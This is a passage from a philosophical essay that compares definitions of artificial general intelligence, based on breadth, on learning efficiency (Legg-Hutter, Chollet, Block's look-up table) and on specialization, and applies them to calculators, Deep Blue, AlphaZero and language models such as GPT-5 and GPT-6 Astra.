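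Level 0 also has an entry in the general column, Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service through which people do small jobs online for pay. It handles a wide range of tasks at a human level. Humans do the work, which is an obvious and good reason not to call it AI, but that reason is about how the work gets done.

This inconsistency does little to weaken the case against counting the calculator as general intelligence, because it affects whether the calculator is *AI*, not whether it is *general*. Even at Level 5, the calculator would still be in the narrow column.

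The heading of the general column requires a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as knowing when to ask for help. A hand-written program with the range of a language model but no ability to learn would fail at least one task in this column. Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. Later in the paper, though, they list it as an open question whether a general system must always be able to do certain tasks, including metacognitive ones.

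A definition of general intelligence as breadth of ability can require learning and still judge a system only by what it can do. A tester can give the system an unfamiliar task and see whether it improves, without asking how it acquired the abilities it already had. A hand-written program that cannot learn would fail this test because it could not improve at the task.

### A formula for breadth

Long before the table, Legg had tried to define intelligence without a list of human tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into mathematics. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or an opponent at chess. The agent's intelligence is a sum over all environments that a computer could simulate:

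Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. A million zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list would reproduce them. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Legg and Hutter wanted to favour agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they observe.

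Suppose there are only four environments, with K = 2, 3, 4 and 5 and weights of 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125. A specialist that performs perfectly at K = 5 and earns nothing elsewhere scores 0.031. A generalist that earns half the possible reward everywhere scores half the sum of the weights, or 0.234. The generalist scores more than seven times as much, although it is mediocre at everything. People who value breadth compare a language model with Deep Blue in roughly the same way.

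But the result depends on the complexity at which the specialist excels. If it were perfect only at K = 2, it would score 0.25 and beat the generalist. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) describes the general problem that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

The choice of reference machine causes another problem. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter take as a strength of the measure. But each bit of difference doubles or halves an environment's weight in the formula, so with a sufficiently odd reference machine, a calculator could score higher than a person. If another machine needed only one bit for the original specialist's environment, and three, four and five bits for the others, the specialist would score 0.5 and the generalist 0.359.

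Nobody can compute the universal intelligence measure exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general way to tell whether they will eventually stop with the right output or run forever. The measure also adds up results from infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

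Legg and Hutter's formula still helps show what very wide breadth would involve. It has no term for learning, and a fixed program could in principle score highly. But an agent is not told which environment it is in, so it can do well across many of them only if it learns this from what happens to it and adapts. Deep Blue did not have to do this because its programmers had built in the rules of chess.

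### Scores on ten human abilities

A usable measure of general intelligence has to start from a list of tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took their list from psychology in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To test for this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities based on test results. They chose ten abilities, weighted each at 10% and adapted human tests for machines.

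| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

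Because the abilities are weighted equally, a specialist can't score well. A program that was perfect at mathematics and could do nothing else would score 10%, and a calculator would get only part of that, plus perhaps a little for speed. Chess isn't on the list, so Deep Blue would score close to zero. GPT-5 scores far higher than both but is still a long way short of AGI by this standard. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models are generally intelligent, as humans are, but Hendrycks and colleagues find that the best model of the previous summer lacked many core abilities. They disagree partly because Chen and colleagues accept gaps if the overall range is wide, while Hendrycks and colleagues require each ability to be at the level of an educated adult.

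GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, so an average may not be the right summary of its abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average can hide a catastrophic deficit behind high scores elsewhere. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero, which seems too harsh. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who cannot recall earlier conversations, and said he would not deny such a patient general intelligence. Most people would agree with him about the patient, though these patients learned a great deal before they fell ill.

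*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with taking its list of abilities from a source that AI researchers cannot revise to suit themselves. Researchers still choose the weights, how to adapt the tests and how to combine the scores, and it is unknown whether an adapted test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. They can also choose a different list. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, again including Legg, proposed their own list of ten faculties, as Fortune (2026) reports. It includes learning, attention and social cognition, none of which has a separate entry in the table above. A system that never learned would lose a tenth of its marks if the DeepMind faculties were weighted equally, and might lose less under the list in the table.

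### One task or many

An eight-digit pocket calculator accepts about 10¹⁶ different pairs of whole numbers to add, but nobody considers it broad, because all those sums are the same task. Domain-independent solvers are harder to classify. A general game player receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and then plays it. A logic solver receives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that there are none. People have put timetables, circuit designs and sudoku puzzles into this form. Such programs can handle an unlimited number of problems without having learned anything.

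One can describe almost any system as performing a single task, so such a description can't settle whether the system is narrow. For example, one can describe the logic solver as only satisfying logical conditions, and a language model as only continuing a text.

The timetable solver meets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's criterion of doing something its designers didn't plan for, because the people who wrote it never envisioned a particular school's timetable. To exclude it, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have to rely on another part of their account, that a user can pose tasks to a general system in ordinary language. Morris and colleagues describe narrow systems as having a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", which probably covers the solver, but they don't specify which tasks make up generality or what share of them a system must master.

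A graded scale avoids some of this difficulty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality from G.0 (no ability in any domain) to G.5 (every human cognitive task). A G.1 system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer its ability even to closely related tasks. A G.2 system masters a group of related tasks "that share a common structure and type of objective", such as board games. A G.3 system works in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity, and a G.4 system works in most human domains. They put AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3.

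On this scale, the calculator and Deep Blue are at G.1. A general game player fits the description of G.2 almost word for word, and a logic solver belongs there too, since all its problems have the same formal structure and the same kind of goal. This makes the solvers broader than Deep Blue and narrower than a language model, which seems right, and we can rank them this way without deciding whether they perform one task or a million.

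The scale still depends on a judgement about which tasks are closely related. A timetable and a circuit look quite unrelated until a person writes both as logical conditions. That person has to notice that the problem has a suitable form, choose the variables and interpret the answer. Crediting the solver with timetabling also credits it with this person's work, much as one might credit Mechanical Turk while ignoring the people who do its work. A language model's user also has to describe the problem, but can do so in ordinary words and leave more of the interpretation to the model. This makes the language model broader than the solver, though the difference is one of degree.

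### The reply to Chen and colleagues

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered the *Nature* commentary by Chen and colleagues in the same journal. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They write that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that the commentary replaced this with success on tests.

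The history of the term only partly supports the critics, since Legg had no clear definition in mind when he suggested it. They also cite Legg and Hutter's measure as a statement of the original standard. That measure supports their demand for a wide range of environments, but it counts only the reward an agent obtains, so it does not support their further claim that definitions based on behaviour are inadequate.

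Quattrociocchi and colleagues' objection to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, is stronger. A high score may come from preparation, as it can in school examinations. They cite a study of medical questions in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. If models fail just outside the tested range, the tests overstate their breadth. A defender of the breadth view can accept this objection because it concerns how to measure breadth, but it weakens Chen and colleagues' claim that there is already enough evidence.

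The critics also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among pictures they had not seen before. This did not show that pigeons could reason abstractly. But a pigeon that sorts photographs is as narrow as Deep Blue, and a breadth test would exclude it without examining its mental processes.

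Their other example, which compares people and language models as judges of news sources, is more telling. The models often gave the same final ratings as the people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently. Such confidence is a failing in anything that has to act on its own judgement, but it is also a difference in behaviour that a test could include. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already recommended improving the test if passing it isn't enough, in response to critics who want to know how a system works as well as what it does.

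Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and rely on people to set up and correct their work. Chen and colleagues deny that the lack of persistent goals matters. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as answering accurately but only when asked. Whether general intelligence requires a system to have its own goals is partly a matter of definition, but poor performance on long tasks counts against a system on any version of the breadth view.

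### The claims of September 2026

Seven months after the commentary, two business leaders made the same claim with much less argument. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era", adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there". That Sunday Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he credited Astra with the achievement. Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre (The Next Web, 2026).

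Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), published within a week. The society therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, though it noted that none is generally accepted. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they do not suggest that Astra is equally good at everything.

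Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, though the test's makers said they were not claiming that Astra was AGI. An expert interviewed about the launch told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. This follows from the breadth view, because a high score on one test, even one as hard as chess once was, shows depth at that test rather than breadth.

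The AGI Society mentions other standards that come closer to measuring breadth. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, for instance, proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. The society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different machines. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem about the flow of fluids. Independent mathematicians had not yet checked it. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. The society treated the proof as evidence of OpenAI's abilities but not of Astra's. By the same rule, a calculator, Deep Blue and MYCIN in one room are three narrow programs. If an engineer connected them and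 thousands of others to a single program that passed each request to the right specialist, the result would be one system with considerable breadth. Anyone who objected that this system could not handle requests its engineers had not prepared for would be asking for the ability to learn.

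## General intelligence as the ability to learn

A system of connected specialised programs could handle many kinds of request because engineers had prepared it for them. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that general intelligence requires the ability to learn new skills, so no set of built-in skills is enough, however wide. On this view, Deep Blue's inability to learn anything else matters more than the fact that it could only play chess.

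### A machine with a reply to everything

Distinguishing this view from the breadth view requires a program that covers as many subjects as a language model but does only what people wrote out for it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a program in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the idea, which he associated with Alan Turing, that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything people say to it.

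Block begins with every conversation that someone could type in an hour. Their number is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them all. To keep the personality consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

When a person types a sentence, the machine searches the recordings for conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the person answers, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth. The machine would reply sensibly in any conversation for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is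 intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

He makes the same point with a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are playing each other. Anyone who finds this out will stop treating the games as evidence of Jones's skill at chess.

Block's machine would even pass a test of learning. A person could spend half an hour teaching it an invented game and the next half hour playing it with the machine. The machine's play would improve as a good pupil's would, because its programmers had foreseen that lesson and every other. Testing whether a system can learn therefore requires a task that is new to its developers as well as to the system.

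*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is right, Block has not shown that judging intelligence requires examining inner processes.

The argument also doesn't transfer directly to Deep Blue. Its engineers could not have beaten Kasparov, and the machine worked out its moves during the game, apart from stored openings. Block denies that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. He expects that any intelligent machine people build will have general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence will then be its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents. Deep Blue had a mechanism for solving problems, though only in chess, and none for learning. Block does not say whether a machine needs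 both. His thought experiment gives a reason to doubt that good answers are enough for intelligence, but it doesn't establish that intelligence also requires learning.

### Whether the size of the table matters

Tim Maudlin described a machine of this kind, a look-up table, as an objection to Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous in 2026. Like Block, he thought that only its programmers were intelligent.

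An obvious reply is that such a table would be too large to exist. Block himself estimated its size. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences and assumed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

Block and Maudlin both consider this irrelevant. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, one conceivable counterexample refutes the definition, even if nobody could build it. Maudlin adds that once we know an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour, how large it has to be is an open question. He thinks language models prove that it can be smaller than the visible universe.

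That last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. Size also matters more than Maudlin allows when we judge a real machine. Every real machine is far too small to hold the table, so one that converses well on almost any subject must work out most of its replies from something much more compact. This doesn't prove that the machine is intelligent, but it does mean we can't dismiss it for the same reason we dismissed the table.

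Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the task of intelligence as avoiding an explosion in the number of possibilities to search. Block considered adding their condition to the definition, which would require an intelligent system to reply sensibly without relying on an impossibly large search. He called this an improvement, but pointed out that it sets a condition on how the system works inside, so anyone who adopts it has conceded his main point.

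Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects to Chen and colleagues on related grounds. Vannacci argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. Establishing general intelligence would require evidence of behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain. But the mechanism of a working computer explains everything it does, so this standard would exclude any machine whose builders understood it, however it behaved. A more useful account would distinguish mechanisms that amount to intelligence from those that don't.

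### Two ways to buy a skill

Chollet tried to provide such an account in 2019. He argued that developers who know a system's task in advance can give it as much skill at that task as they like, in either of two ways.

One way to give a program skill without intelligence is to build in knowledge, which Chollet calls priors. If an engineer writes a chatbot's answer to each anticipated query as an if-then rule, nobody expects it to answer a query the engineer left out. Such a chatbot is a small version of Block's machine. Chollet compares it to the ink and paper of a written proof, since both record the result of a person's thinking and neither is intelligent.

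Developers can also produce skill by using large amounts of data. Suppose a program stores every training situation with the right response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and responds in the same way. This program learns, since its behaviour comes from data, and with enough data it could play any video game well, but it is still close to a look-up table. Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play at the team game Dota 2 and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

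For Chollet, learning is therefore necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. He looks for generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike those met before. Generalisation comes in degrees. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every continuation doesn't generalise at all, because nothing about its task is uncertain. A classifier that recognises cats in new photographs generalises locally, to new examples of a familiar task. A car that could drive itself anywhere would generalise broadly. Chollet reserves the term "general intelligence" for the ability to take on entirely new kinds of task, which people have.

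Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers too. Block's machine never meets a situation that is new to its developers, so it does not generalise in the stricter sense that he calls developer-aware.

### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. For systems that have to reach a set level of skill, he writes this as:

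I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The scope is the range of tasks. For comparisons with people, Chollet would use tasks that people can learn. θ is the level of skill that counts as success at a task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. C is a curriculum, the series of situations and feedback a system goes through in training, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that lead to success, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

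The fraction at the end is the most important part of the formula. Chollet measures each of its terms relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough, called the solution here. This length is the Kolmogorov complexity that Legg and Hutter also used.

- **Priors (P)** are the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant information that training provides and the system has not yet absorbed, also as a share of the solution. If a slow learner has to see something several times, it counts each time, so E can be greater than 1.
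- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

The first and last of these can be written as:

P = [H(S) − H(S | I₀)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | R, I₀) / H(S)

S is the solution, I₀ is the system before training, and R is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | I₀) is the length of the shortest program that could produce S given I₀.

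The table gives invented values for four systems at one task. To keep the arithmetic simple, every system is certain to succeed, and ω and θ are both 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner, which needs every lesson twice | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Finished program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner trained on everything in the test | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

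The finished program already contains the solution, so producing the solution from it takes almost no further instructions. H(S | R, I₀) is therefore close to zero, which makes the developer-aware generalisation difficulty (GD) close to zero, and with it the whole score.

The penalty for priors alone would not have separated the finished program from the fast learner. Priors and experience add up to 1 for both, since the program began with everything it needed and the learner acquired what it lacked. Chollet also defines a simpler generalisation difficulty that ignores what the system contains at the start. If the formula used that version, and its value for this task were 0.6, both systems would score 0.6.

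The last row shows what happens when developers use training data to produce the skill. If training covers everything in the test, the shortest program that does perfectly in training is also good enough for the test, so the generalisation difficulty is again zero.

### Calculators, Deep Blue and AlphaZero

A calculator scores zero because its designers built in the solution to every sum it accepts. A hand-written program with a thousand such skills would also score zero, because the formula averages over tasks and each task would contribute nothing.

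Deep Blue is slightly harder to classify. Chollet lists it among systems that consist entirely of built-in priors, yet it played well in positions that neither it nor its engineers had seen before, and under his informal account even a fixed program with hand-written rules can generalise to some extent. But the formula measures how a system turns information into new skill, and Deep Blue had all its skill before the first move, so its score is close to zero however well it played. The changes its engineers made between games would count as its own learning only if we treated the engineers as part of the system.

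AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, did learn. It started with the rules of a game and became extremely strong at chess, shogi and Go by playing millions of games against itself. Chollet would separate the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen version of its abilities at one task. In AlphaZero's case, the training procedure is the system that learns, and the trained network that plays chess is a skill program. On this account, intelligence belongs only to the training procedure, even though the network beats people.

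The procedure still wouldn't score highly. It can generate unlimited practice games, so training prepares it for nearly everything it meets in a match, and the generalisation difficulty is low. Its scope is also narrow. In 2019, Chollet knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. DeepMind has since applied the method to other problems, but only after its researchers adapted it.

Other learning systems of that period compared similarly with people. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) adopted Chollet's definition and wrote that leading systems for games and image recognition often needed several orders of magnitude more experience or built-in knowledge than people or other animals. They cited a model trained on one video game that did no better than chance when researchers gave it different tasks within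 the same game.

### What a language model learns, and when

It is harder to apply the definition to a language model, because people disagree about which part of its history counts as learning.

If the whole training process is treated as the learner, it acquires a vast range of skills very inefficiently. According to a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, it isn't clear whether training has become much more data-efficient over the last few years. Developers have mainly supplied more and better data, which in Chollet's terms is buying skill. Even reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a checker identifies the successful attempts, can be seen as a way to use computing power to produce good training examples.

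One could also judge ChatGPT by its finished network alone. The network's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so on this view it resembles AlphaZero's chess network, a skill program with no intelligence of its own. ChatGPT would then differ from Deep Blue in how it was developed and how much it can do, but neither would learn while in use.

In-context learning is a reason to qualify the claim that a model with fixed parameters cannot learn. Suppose a user invents an operation ◊ and writes that 3 ◊ 4 = 14, 1 ◊ 5 = 12 and 2 ◊ 2 = 8, then asks for 6 ◊ 3. A model that answers 18 has found a rule that fits the examples, which is to add the numbers and double the result. A calculator cannot use the examples. The model can because it calculates each piece of its reply from all the text so far, so what the user wrote affects the result even though no parameter changes. The new ability disappears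 when the conversation ends, unless the user or the surrounding software saves notes and adds them to the next one.

If this counts as learning, the trained network is a learner and each conversation is a short curriculum. But Chollet's definitions also allow the opposite conclusion, because a frozen skill program can have a working memory and adapt to new situations within its task. If a language model's task is to continue any text, then an invented operation such as ◊ is a new situation within that task, and the model is a skill program. But if every invented operation is a separate task, the model has acquired a skill from three examples. The formula can't determine which way of dividing up tasks is right, because it takes a list of tasks as given.

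Even on the more generous reading, everything the model absorbed in training now counts as priors. It could already add and double before the user wrote anything, and its training data probably included many puzzles with made-up symbols, so the generalisation difficulty of ◊ is low. To score well, a model would have to learn, from a few examples, tasks for which its training had prepared it poorly. In 2019 Chollet thought neural networks were little better at this than the program that matches new situations to stored ones. He accepted that later methods might do better, but thought high skill alone could not prove that they did. He therefore designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to test the ability directly.

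The dispute over language models is partly about what counts as a task and partly about how far in-context learning can go beyond the training data. These questions don't arise for a calculator or Deep Blue, because neither learns anything new under any interpretation.

### Slow learners

Chen and colleagues use the example of two chess masters, one of whom took ten times as long to reach the same level, to argue that slow learning does not indicate lower intelligence. Chollet separates skill from intelligence, so he could agree that the two play equally well, but his formula for intelligence would still give the faster learner a higher score if both began with the same knowledge.

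The example also compares two people who both learned to play, so it gives no reason to count a program that never learned anything as intelligent. Someone can believe that slow learners are as intelligent as fast ones and still exclude Deep Blue because it does not learn. If Chen and colleagues are right, they have answered people who think language models learn too slowly, but not people who think a trained model no longer learns.

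Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, thought the example missed how large the difference in data is. She suggested that a baby recognises a pattern, whereas a language model depends on the sheer quantity of data.

Chollet accepts that children start with some knowledge of objects, agents, small numbers and space. A defender of language models might argue that much of a baby's learning therefore took place during evolution. But Chollet points out that humans inherit very little information this way, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time, so babies can't have inherited any English or any knowledge of chess.

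The comparison depends on which resource we want a learner to save. Chollet measures efficiency by information and mentions computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives. A language model processes more text in a few months of training than a person could read in many lifetimes, so it might seem more efficient than a person if we measured time. Information is the natural choice for someone who cares about unfamiliar tasks, because those may offer very few examples to learn from.

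### People who cannot form new memories

The patients with Korsakoff's syndrome whom David Duffy compared to language models are a harder case. If general intelligence is the ability to learn, these patients seem to have lost it, yet many can hold a conversation and work through a problem.

One reply is that people whom illness has left unable to learn still count as generally intelligent because they learned a great deal before they fell ill. This preserves the link between intelligence and learning, but it makes past learning enough. A language model would then meet the learning requirement, because it acquired its knowledge by learning during training. AlphaZero's chess network would meet it too, so anyone who gives this reply must also require breadth to exclude the network.

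Another reply is that the patients still learn over short periods. Someone who can follow the rules of a new card game for ten minutes has learned something, even if they forget it by the afternoon. Chollet's formula is compatible with this because it does not require long-term memory. For simplicity, he assumes that a learner starts each task with only its built-in priors, though he says researchers could extend the formula to lifelong learning. But if ten minutes of learning is enough for the patient, it is hard to see why learning within a conversation should not count for a language model.

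Someone could also accept the consequence that the patients have lost part of their general intelligence. This is less harsh if intelligence comes in degrees, as Chollet thinks. Hendrycks and colleagues treated memory similarly, as one part of an overall score.

The objection therefore succeeds against any definition that requires lasting memory. It also weakens the case for excluding language models just because their parameters are fixed. It doesn't support counting a calculator or Deep Blue as generally intelligent, because they did not learn in the past and can't learn even for ten minutes.

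### Whether intelligence is more than efficient learning

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. He reports that others have asked whether Chollet's definition covers creativity. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich consulted, questioned whether any model could match the common usage of "intelligence" and asked what real phenomenon Chollet's model captures.

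This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have found the true meaning of "intelligence", but Chollet makes no such claim. He writes that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful to researchers. If his definition is only a research tool, though, Deep Blue's near-zero score on it can't show that people who call the machine intelligent are misusing the word.

Gurevich also finds that the formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on the choice of reference machine or programming language. Suppose 1 bit of a 100-bit solution is missing, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes everything a million bits longer, the same task's difficulty becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1.

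The effect on a finished program is even worse. If it contains 99 of the 100 bits and gets no training, its priors are 0.99 and its score is 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.01. In the longer language, its priors shrink to about 0.0001 and its score rises above 10,000. The near-zero score for Deep Blue therefore depends on a sensible choice of language. Gurevich accepts that choosing a language with as little built into it as possible would work in principle, but he adds that nobody can compute these lengths or even approximate them to within a fixed error.

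Gurevich concludes that the mathematics is best taken as inspiration and that Chollet's approach doesn't really rest on it. That seems right for these examples, since we don't need to measure the length of any program to tell that a calculator learns nothing. The formula would be most useful for comparing a person with a language model, where priors and experience are both large and differ in kind, but nobody can calculate it for that case.

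### Related definitions

Two other researchers also include learning in their definitions but don't measure its efficiency. Murray Shanahan describes artificial general intelligence as AI that is not specialised for particular tasks but can learn to perform as broad a range of them as a person can. A system that needed a thousand lifetimes of data for each new skill could still qualify if it eventually learned them, so Chen and colleagues' slow chess master is not a counterexample to this definition. A hand-written program with the range of a language model would not qualify, because Shanahan requires a system to be able to learn tasks, not just perform them.

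Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has to handle unexpected tasks in limited time, without all the knowledge it needs. A calculator does not qualify because it has all the knowledge it needs for every sum it accepts. Deep Blue worked with limited time and incomplete knowledge, since it could not search to the end of the game, but it did not adapt. A language model can take on unexpected requests, and whether it adapts depends again on whether in-context learning counts. Wang's definition does not require human-level skill or a human range of tasks, so it would include a modest program that keeps adapting to its surroundings and exclude a far more capable one that has stopped adapting.

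## The view that nobody is generally intelligent, humans included

The definitions based on breadth and on learning both treat people as the clear case of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argue that people are specialists too, and that human abilities look general only because people judge them by tasks that people can do. If they are right, humans lack generality too, so it makes no sense to exclude Deep Blue for lacking it.

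### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

Goldfeder and colleagues think people give two circular reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that humanity can specialise in any given task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. In their view, each reason defines generality by what humans do and then treats humans as the model of it.

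They challenge the ordinary adult to play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. Their example for humanity as a whole is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other people. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun put this more bluntly ("Chess. We suck"), arguing that people are too slow and have too little memory to explore a large tree of moves.

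Goldfeder and colleagues attribute these limits to evolution, which adapted people to the tasks that mattered for survival. Walking across a room is easy for a person and hard for a robot, while chess is the other way round, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. Some animals have skills people can't match, such as finding their way by echoes.

The Carlsen argument shows that even the best humans play chess far below the level that is possible, but this concerns the depth of their ability rather than its breadth. Deep Blue would be just as narrow if no stronger program existed. Carlsen loses to Stockfish, but he can hold a conversation and could learn a new card game in an evening. His defeats would count against his breadth only if an ability had to be close to the best possible to count at all.

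The best human play is also closer to perfect in some games than in others. Checkers has been proved to be a draw when both sides play perfectly, which gives an absolute standard for that game, and Marion Tinsley's record suggests that the best human play was not far from it.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem assumes

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They summarise it as showing that no single learning algorithm or search strategy works best for every problem.

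Suppose two switches, A and B, control a lamp in some unknown way. Together the switches have four settings, and the lamp is either on or off at each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible wirings. A learner that assumes at most one switch matters sees what the lamp does at three settings and predicts what it will do at the fourth, with both switches up. If the lamp is off when both switches are down, off when only B is up and on when only A is up, the learner decides that A controls the lamp and predicts "on".

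| Wirings | Number | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| At most one switch matters | 6 | 6 |
| Both switches matter | 10 | 2 |
| **All** | **16** | **8** |

The learner always predicts the fourth setting correctly when its assumption is true. Six of the ten wirings that break the assumption produce the same three observations as a simpler wiring, so the learner predicts incorrectly for those six. In the other four, the observations contradict the assumption, so the learner has to guess, and any fixed guess is right for two of them. Over all sixteen wirings, the learner is right half the time. Every other method does equally well, because any three observations leave two possible wirings, one with the lamp on at the fourth setting and one with it off.

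The theorem depends on giving every possible problem equal weight. If most real lamps have one working switch, the learner gains a great advantage by assuming so. With ten switches there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible wirings, and almost none of them can be described much more briefly than by listing all 1,024 results. Very few of the problems people face are that patternless. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives simple environments more weight.

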